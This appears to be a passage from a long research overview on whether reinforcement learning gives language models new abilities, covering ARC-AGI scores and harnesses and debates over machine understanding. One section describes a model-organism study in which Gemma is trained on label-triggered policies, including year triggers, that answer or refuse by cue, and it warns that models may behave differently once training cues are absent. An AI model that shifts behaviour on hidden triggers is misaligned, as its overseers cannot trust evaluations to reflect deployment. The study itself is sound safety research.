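Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. ProRL's developers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they argued that it could now solve problems that the original model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 3,404 questions, with as many as 16,384 attempts per question on some tasks. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the original never solved, but failed on 175 that the original had solved at least once. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model that solves a question once in 4,096 attempts on average will fail every attempt in about 37% of runs of 4,096. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

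The totals don't show how much more reliable the model became. On a hard task, colouring a network of points, the first version of the trained model was right 96% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the original. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every problem. On a task about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and the original 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the original 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

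Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 falls. Developers often let a model attempt each training problem only eight times. If one attempt succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8. At that rate, the problem's pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is $1-(7/8)^{256}$, or practically 100%. More training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, and the model may stop solving other problems that it solved only rarely.

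In their main experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 on two hard tests from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it failed on a larger number that the original had solved. When the researchers trained only on problems that had gone unsolved in eight attempts, pass@256 on the hard tests rose above the original model's.

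They then developed a method that trains mostly on such problems. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, an increase of three problems out of 30. On the other three tests, the difference was at most 0.4 percentage points. So the losses that Yue and colleagues found are partly avoidable, but there is little evidence that this method adds new abilities.

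### How much pretraining does reinforcement learning need?

Researchers disagree partly because nobody knows exactly what the tested models saw in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. Each problem combined a set number of operations with a setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. An answer counted as correct only if every step and the result were right.

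In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on these problems but did not raise pass@128, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, did raise pass@128. It also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the original models almost never solved. The gain reached 42 percentage points when the training problems were neither too easy nor too hard. This explains why studies tend to find new abilities on unusual tasks but not on standard mathematics tests, which pretraining covers well.

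A second experiment tested how much the model has to know about a setting before reinforcement learning. Pretraining included problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, but only the simplest problems, with two operations, in another. Half of the problems used for reinforcement learning came from the second setting, including its hardest ones. Reinforcement learning did not teach the model to solve problems in the second setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but at 1% the model learned to solve even those with 20 operations.

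This is encouraging for thinly covered subjects, since the few examples needed were also the easiest to write. But 1% in this study is about 100 million of the 10 billion pretraining tokens, and most subjects in the long tail of web text have a far smaller share. The experiment doesn't show whether the share or the number of examples matters. If the number matters, a subject with a tiny share of a very large corpus may still have enough examples.

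*Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar threshold for combining skills. With reinforcement learning, models that had seen examples of two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts, while models that had learned only the separate skills did not improve. The paper notes that an earlier study taught models to combine skills without such examples.

The Manufactoria result also seems to conflict with the 1% threshold, because the language was entirely new to Qwen3-4B. A likely explanation is that Qwen3-4B had learned general programming skills from a large amount of ordinary code, whereas Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained their 100-million-parameter models only on arithmetic problems. A model probably needs some experience with the required steps, but it may not matter much whether that experience came from the same task.

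### Puzzles designed to be new

These studies used small models because researchers can control their training. For the leading models, the closest substitute is a test made of unpublished problems. The best-known series of such tests is ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs.

ARC-AGI-1 uses the kind of coloured-grid puzzles described in the section on longer problems. Each task has its own rule, so remembering the answers to old tasks doesn't help. ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format but concentrates on tasks that combine several rules, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The makers of ARC-AGI-2 kept only tasks that at least two people had solved.

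For five years, most AI systems scored below 20% on ARC-AGI-1. The table shows later results. Figures for the first two models come from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), those for the third from Alberto's newsletter commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and those for the last from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC-AGI-3 did not exist when the first two models were tested.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
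|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7, May 2025 | 21.2% | 0.9% | – |
| o3, May 2025 | 53.0% | 3.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | over 90% | over 90% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to try out the actions, work out what counts as winning, and then win. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people without any preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%.

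These scores measure efficiency as well as success. On each level that a model completes, it scores

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where h is the number of actions a person needed and a is the number the model needed. A model that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 scores 1%. Squaring makes improvement look more dramatic than it is, because a model that goes from five times the human number of actions to twice that number goes from 4% to 25%.

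Still, the low scores at launch reflect failure, not just slow play. ARC Prize planned to stop models at five times the human number of actions, so a completed level would earn at least 4%. With that limit, a model averaging 0.5% can have completed at most about an eighth of the test, with later levels weighted more heavily, as in the scoring.

The human standard has also varied. The Decoder's report describes it as the second-best of ten first-time players, but *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses a player near the middle, who is easier to match. This may be why Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.25% at launch to 0.50% in the paper's April revision.

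The best score then rose quickly. Alberto reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. A model that completed every level with about 26% more actions than the human standard would score 62.7%.

### Two harnesses and two scores

GPT-6 Astra also has a second score, 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores come from different harnesses, which control what the model can remember while it plays:

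- With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep.
- The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning in a form that outsiders cannot read. When the conversation gets long, the software condenses the older parts so that the model can still use them.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built. A person who forgot their train of thought after every move and had only a notebook would also play worse, so Astra's lower score in the Standard harness partly measures how well it takes notes. Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than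 with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

Neither harness tells the model how to play. In tests by ARC Prize and Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-made harness that did, and it scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet makes the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

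Scores are comparable only within the same harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% both come from the Standard harness. News reports often compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which comes from a different harness, and so greatly exaggerate the difference between the models. In OpenAI's own test, Sol scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed conversations (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

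A failure counts as a systematic breakdown only if it persists when the model can reason and use tools. By that standard, the failures seen at launch had almost disappeared in Astra six months later.

### Difficult mathematics and unfamiliar games

A model can fail at games that untrained people solve and still do very well at advanced mathematics. OpenAI found Sol's low score puzzling because, by its account, the same model had solved long-standing open math problems, such as the cycle double cover conjecture. A task's difficulty for people is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty for a model.

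Reinforcement learning may be one reason, since much of it has used mathematics and programming problems. A developer can collect many such problems with known answers and reward a model for solving them. Open problems have no known answer to check against, although a computer can verify a proof written in a formal language.

Research is even harder to reward automatically, because someone has to judge whether a result is valuable. If reinforcement learning mainly improves skills that a program can check, models should improve at writing code for research sooner than at choosing good research questions.

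### Better generalisation or wider training data?

Newer models may score higher on ARC-AGI-3 because they generalise better, or because developers have added similar games to the training data. In the second case, the test would no longer be very different from the training data.

ARC Prize favours the first explanation. It attributes Claude Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, and reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. ARC Prize also publishes its results, recordings of the games and its testing code, so others can check how the models play. But the recordings don't show where a model learned to play this way, and practice on thousands of similar games could produce the same behaviour.

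The labs have disclosed much less about training. The Decoder notes that Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's gain, and that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the test's format became public. Anthropic could have paid people to label useful actions and failed attempts in similar puzzles, or rewarded the model for exploring and discovering rules. There is no evidence that it trained the model on the test itself. OpenAI's report on the two settings explains why one model can get two very different scores, but not why Astra does so much better than Sol in the same harness.

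Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, provides some evidence for wider training data. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data specific to the genre, but he can't tell from the test what data Anthropic used. Differences on single games can also be due to chance.

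Each time models mastered one version of ARC-AGI, they started close to zero on the next. This would happen if they had learned each format separately, but the low starting scores are also partly a result of how ARC Prize chooses the tasks. It designs every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

The strongest evidence for better generalisation comes from tasks that developers had little reason or time to prepare for, such as the problems in esoteric programming languages that GPT-5.4 solved when run as an agent. Training on the same kind of task is unlikely to explain those results.

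Both explanations can be right. In experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, a small amount of simple material in pretraining allowed models to learn to solve much harder problems through reinforcement learning. Adding some games to the training data might likewise teach a model to explore and test hypotheses in quite different games. That would be real generalisation, but it would depend on developers noticing and filling the gap. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% therefore doesn't measure how much better models have become at unfamiliar tasks in general.

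Testers could learn more by developing a new format in secret and testing several generations of models on the day they publish it. If newer models generalise better, scores should rise steadily from older models to newer ones, even though no developer could have prepared for the test. Laboratories could also state whether they trained on games or puzzles in the style of a benchmark.

### Gains that stay in the training setting

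Wider training data helps only if what a model learns from it carries over to other settings. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), small models learned a procedure for finding the smallest set of features that settles a decision, but only part of what they learned carried over. On decision rules with other features, they still kept checking until their set was sufficient, but it was often no longer the smallest one. They found the right set 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 92% for a model trained on those rules.

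Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a more extreme case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They put a label, A or B, in front of multiple-choice science questions and trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. The researchers call each character a conditional policy because its behaviour depends on the label. After training, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, whichever label it saw.

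Next, they used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model soon answered as Alice every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%. On the same questions labelled B, it fell from 40% to zero, because Alice refuses them. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

A simplified model shows why. Suppose the two policies have weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and earn average rewards $r_i$ on the training questions. If training can change only the weights, it pushes the score behind each weight in proportion to

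$$w_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the mixture. If Alice earns 0.6 and Bob earns nothing, and both have a weight of one half, the average is 0.3. The push is then +0.15 for Alice and −0.15 for Bob, and it continues in the same direction until Bob has practically disappeared. Nothing in this process depends on what Alice does with questions labelled B, because they never come up in training.

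The model still had the knowledge it needed, since the questions were identical. Its final accuracy of 63% on label A was also close to the 65% it had scored before any of this training. Reinforcement learning had only changed which behaviour it showed. The same pattern appeared in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and when the two policies differed in reasoning language (English or Chinese) instead of name.

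In another version, the labels were years. Training on questions marked 2025 improved the model's answers for 2025 but not for 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 did not improve its answers for 2027. A developer who kept retraining this model on recent tasks would see good results every time, but the model would still fail on the next year's tasks.

These models failed because the researchers had first taught them to treat the labels differently. Barzdukas and colleagues say that the failures they created may not closely resemble those that arise naturally, so the work shows that such failures can occur, but not how often they do. But real training tasks also have recognisable features, such as a standard format or an automatic checker. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, another account of this work, warns that a model may learn such cues and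 behave differently without them. A benchmark in the same format as the training tasks would contain the same cues, so it would not reveal the problem.

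## What do these failures show about whether models understand?

A model can have simulated understanding, meaning that it answers questions well covered by its training data as if it understood them, but lacks the ability needed to answer unfamiliar ones.

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes how BERT, a Google language model from 2018, did almost as well as people on a test about arguments. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. BERT had to choose whether the statement that fitted this argument was that car theft is a felony or that it is not. Other researchers noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When they changed the questions so that these words no longer predicted the answer, BERT did no better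 than guessing.

### From failure to lack of understanding

For larger models, which rarely fail so completely, the argument needs four premises:

1. Models do much worse where their training data are thin, even when the problems are no harder.
2. They do worse because they lack an ability, not because something about the test keeps them from using it.
3. A system that understood the subject would have this ability.
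4. A system that lacks it does not understand the familiar cases either, however well it does on them.

If all four are true, a model's success on familiar problems is only simulated understanding.

The premise about thin data is well supported for some models and tasks. For example, GPT-4 decoded a common cipher far better than a rare one that takes the same steps. The evidence is weaker for the puzzle about Alice's brothers and sisters, because nobody has linked the swings in accuracy to the training data. Failures to recall rarely mentioned birthdays are irrelevant, because understanding would not help anyone work them out. The argument can therefore apply to a particular model doing a particular task, but not to language models in general.

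### The Chinese Room and the lookup table

Some sceptical arguments do not depend on failures. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with books of rules. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols, follows the rules and passes back good answers in Chinese. The room seems to understand Chinese, though the man doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer can't understand anything just by following rules for symbols.

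A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise all the rules and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what the symbols meant.

The room in Searle's thought experiment never gives a bad answer, so models' failures on unfamiliar problems don't strengthen his argument. A model that never failed wouldn't refute it either.

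Ned Block, another philosopher, described a simpler machine in 1981. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and replies with the next line. It could pass any test of that length, but Block thought it obvious that the machine had no intelligence of its own. He concluded that intelligence depends on both a system's answers and how it produces them.

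Nobody could build this machine, because even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be $10^{1000}$ conversations of 1,000 words, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. A language model has to use a more compact method. But a lookup table small enough to build would be a clear example of simulated understanding, since it would answer every stored question correctly and no others.

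### What an octopus could learn from text

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things that people use expressions to convey:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Understanding an expression means getting from it to the intent behind it. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open. A model that only predicts text receives expressions without the intents, so it has no evidence about how the two are related.

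They illustrate this with two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how one person replies to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts, it sends back praise that followed similar messages in the past, and she accepts it. Then a bear attacks, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar request.

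Unlike Searle's room, the octopus eventually fails to pass as a person. Bender and Koller argue that people constantly want to say new things, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. Failures on unfamiliar inputs therefore support their argument, and success on them should count against it.

But they also discuss programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. If these programs became as accurate as those trained on translations, they write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they would instead infer that accurate translation does not require understanding. With this reasoning, almost no success by a model could count against their argument.

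The argument also applies only to models trained solely to predict text. To show what such models lack, Bender and Koller imagine one trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing what any program does, and then asked to run a program. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair inputs with their expected outputs. Bender and Koller accepted that a model able to use these tests would have a partial connection to something beyond the code. Reinforcement learning now gives models much more evidence of this kind, because software runs their programs and rewards the ones that work. Many models also train on images. Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that today's leading models have learned no meaning.

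*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, gave the sceptical view its best-known image, the parrot. The paper is mainly about the risks of ever larger models, but it also describes a language model as stringing together pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to go together, without reference to meaning. This description covers both how models work and whether they understand. It is wrong about how at least some networks work, such as the small one that adds numbers by placing them on circles, though that network may still not understand what a number is.

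### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Teachers usually assume that a student who can define a haiku can also recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong.

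Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation f of a concept as a function that marks every example as valid (1) or invalid (0), with f* as the correct interpretation. A set of questions is a keystone if every human misinterpretation differs from f* on at least one of them. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way no person does, and so agree with f* on the whole keystone but not elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. If it occurs, a good score on a human exam doesn't show that a model has understood the subject.

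They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could use it:

- It wrongly judged whether something was an example of the concept about 28% of the time. The published figure is 0.55, because the researchers doubled this error rate so that guessing would score 1.
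- When it had to write an example that met certain conditions, it failed 40% of the time. Claude 3.5 failed 23% of the time and Qwen2-VL 62%.
- When it had to edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one, it also failed 40% of the time.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, then completed one with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it recognised that it didn't. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a similar earlier study, in which GPT-4 and other models often could not answer questions about AI-generated text.

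Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write examples and non-examples of a concept, then judge in a separate query whether each one fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, but the reasoning model o3-mini did so in fewer than 2%. If a model can apply the concept correctly to recognize its own mistake, confusion about the concept can't fully explain that mistake.

#### How strong is the evidence?

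The study has no human scores. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a forum post, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes in their appendix, but selected examples don't show how often people would make mistakes on the whole test. The post also criticises the use of 40 responses from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Its writer still regards the results as some evidence of poor generalisation and doubts that people would fail 20–30% of the time. That range comes from halving all three published failure rates, but the researchers had doubled only the rate for judging examples, so the models' failure rates for writing and editing examples were 40%, twice the post's figure.

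Defining a concept correctly might be too weak a test of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required models to judge several examples correctly, and found that models did only slightly better on ten further questions. However, they counted a concept as understood only if a model answered all ten correctly, so a model that gets 90% of such questions right would pass only 35% of the time.

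In an automated test, models that had answered an exam question correctly wrote new questions about the same concept, answered them, and graded their own answers. The grades were unexpected 31% of the time. For example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then rejected its own answer. Mancoridis and colleagues call 31% a lower limit because a model may also approve a wrong answer. But it is a lower limit only if every mistake shows a misunderstanding of the concept, and some may be slips. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3 in the test with examples but more often in this one, so the two tests don't seem to measure the same thing.

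The results would fit the idea of simulated understanding if text on the web defined these concepts far more often than it applied them to cases like those in the test. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure it. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so newer models may have much lower error rates.

### Competence and performance

A failure shows that a model lacks an ability only if nothing else prevented it from succeeding. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. An English speaker who slips and says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

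Babies seem to expect things to fall, even though they drop their toys. In experiments, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They drop their toys because they can't control their hands well. Removing such an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of English, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar.

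In experiments with esoteric programming languages, GPT-5.4 stopped failing at Whitespace once it could build its own tools, but Kimi K2.5 had similar tools and still failed most of the problems. Similarly, failing to recall a rare fact doesn't always mean a model lacks it, since models have often stored facts that they can't recall without reasoning.

Both success and failure on a test can mislead. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) notes that a student can pass by cheating, or know the material but fail out of anxiety. Psychologists guard against both errors when they study people, but language model researchers guard almost only against giving models too much credit. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a base model may fail a test about other people's false beliefs because it can't answer in the required format, even though it gives the right completion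 a higher probability. People also often get instructions and practice trials that models don't.

A model's defender could explain away any failure as a problem of performance rather than ability. To prevent this, researchers should name the obstacle before they remove it, and their help must not supply the missing ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved most of the Brainfuck problems when researchers gave it a code library, but the library supplied what the model had been unable to build.

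### How people reason about unfamiliar content

If understanding required equal accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar problems, people would often fall short too. For example, the argument "all dogs are animals, and some animals are pets, so some dogs are pets" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. The same reasoning would show that some dogs are fish, because some animals are fish. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

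In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave newly written problems of this kind to people and to models including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. People and models were both more accurate when the logic agreed with what they already believed, and were especially prone to accept an argument because its conclusion was believable.

They also used a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule, but many people choose D and 3. People find the puzzle easier when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least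 21, and they then check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. In an earlier study, even academic mathematicians solved the abstract version less than half the time.

Lampinen and colleagues had everyone choose exactly two cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six. People did not do significantly better than that overall, though the slowest 15% did, only with realistic rules. Most of the models also did better with realistic rules than with abstract ones, and the larger models generally did better than people. Models made the mistake of choosing a card like F, which can't break the rule, more often than people did. Writing out a chain of thought helped some of the stronger models with the abstract rules.

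When mathematicians get the card puzzle wrong, nobody concludes that they don't understand the word "if". Lampinen and colleagues therefore suggest that abstract reasoning may come in degrees in both people and models. Razeghi and colleagues found that models are more accurate with common numbers, and Lampinen and colleagues object to critics who cite this as a reason to doubt that models reason at all. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability.

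These results do not excuse every failure, because GPT models did worse with altered alphabets than with the usual one, while people did about equally well with both. Researchers therefore have to compare people and models on the same task. The similarities may also have different causes. Models may have copied human mistakes from their training text. Or believable conclusions may be right more often, in life and in text, so that people and models separately learned to favour them.

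### Degrees and kinds of understanding

A model that clearly lacks an ability may still partly understand the subject. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining a rough estimate of the sum with the correct last digit, rather than by recalling a stored answer. This method would fail with long numbers, but it works on many sums the model has never seen.

A model's accuracy can also differ greatly between concepts. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) groups coloured-grid puzzles by concept. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 80% on puzzles about centres and 48% on puzzles about horizontal and vertical. Saying only that this model does or doesn't understand space would leave out most of what the test found.

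Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that machines may understand differently from people. They describe human understanding as based on compact models of cause and effect, which need little data. Language models instead learn enormous numbers of statistical connections. This can produce excellent predictions without a general law, as when a network predicted orbits accurately without learning Newton's law of gravity. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether calling such connections "shortcuts" would still make sense if they worked as well as human concepts.

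Researchers disagree. In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer don't define understanding or explain how to test for it. Without a definition, "another kind of understanding" could describe any successful program, including Block's lookup table.

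Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, define levels of understanding by the mechanisms inside a network. They find structures that could support something like understanding. But unlike people, models use many different mechanisms in parallel, so a model may have a general method for a task and still use cruder ones.

### Models as simulators

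The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, proposed that a model trained to predict text is best seen as a simulator of whatever could have produced that text. It can continue a page written by an expert or by a confused student. The essay calls these simulated characters simulacra, and their beliefs and abilities aren't necessarily the model's own.

On this account, a wrong answer is weak evidence of what a model can do, because a mistake may be the most accurate continuation of a prompt that reads like a bad exam paper. A right answer shows that the model can simulate someone who knows it. That is enough for many purposes, since a program that simulates adding two numbers actually adds them, even though simulating other things, such as a storm, doesn't produce them.

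The account also predicts how models fail on subjects that rarely appear in their training data. Few pages may mention a particular minor painter, but thousands contain biographies of painters. The model has learned the form of a biography well, so it is likely to write a fluent one with invented dates. Likewise, when GPT-4 could not decode a message, it produced famous lines from *Hamlet*.

However, the account predicts less as the training data get thinner. The probability of a continuation y after a prompt x is

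$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)}$$

If the source of the training text would never produce the prompt x, then P(x, y) and P(x) are both zero, so the probability of a continuation y given x, P(x, y)/P(x), is undefined. The model therefore has no correct continuation to simulate. Its output depends on what it learned from other texts, and we can't predict that output just from knowing that the model is a simulator.

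Long outputs create another problem, because a model continues from its own text, which can drift away from anything in its training data. Suppose the model gives each token it writes, on average, 1% more probability than the source of that data would. After 100 tokens, the text is about 2.7 times as probable under the model as under the source, and after 1,000 tokens it is about 21,000 times as probable. Every sentence may look normal, but the source would hardly ever produce the whole text. The model then has to continue a kind of text that was rare in its training data, which may lead to more mistakes.

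Post-training changes this. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own long answers, including ones with mistakes, so such answers become familiar. But the rewards favour answers that work over answers that are typical, so the model is also no longer just simulating the source of its pretraining text.

### What behaviour can establish

Behavioural tests can show whether a model is reliable. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which a model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and not by coincidence. If a model solves 100 out of 100 problems drawn at random from some source, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on that source is below about 3%. That bound may not hold for problems from other sources.

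A model's behaviour can also show transfer, meaning that it solves problems that differ from its training data in a known way. This is the best evidence against simulated understanding, because a model that only appears to understand should fail on such problems. The evidence is convincing only when researchers know enough about the training data to rule out close copies of the problems.

But behaviour can't settle whether a model's words have meaning for it. Bender and Koller hold that meaning requires a connection between words and communicative intents. Someone who thinks meaning lies in how words relate to one another could agree with them about every test score and still disagree about whether the model's words have meaning.

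Behaviour is even weaker evidence of experience than of understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer mention the argument that people know what a tickle is because they have bodies, while a language model has only the word. A model trained on people's descriptions of tickling would learn to write convincing ones whether or not it felt anything, so its descriptions are not evidence that it feels anything.
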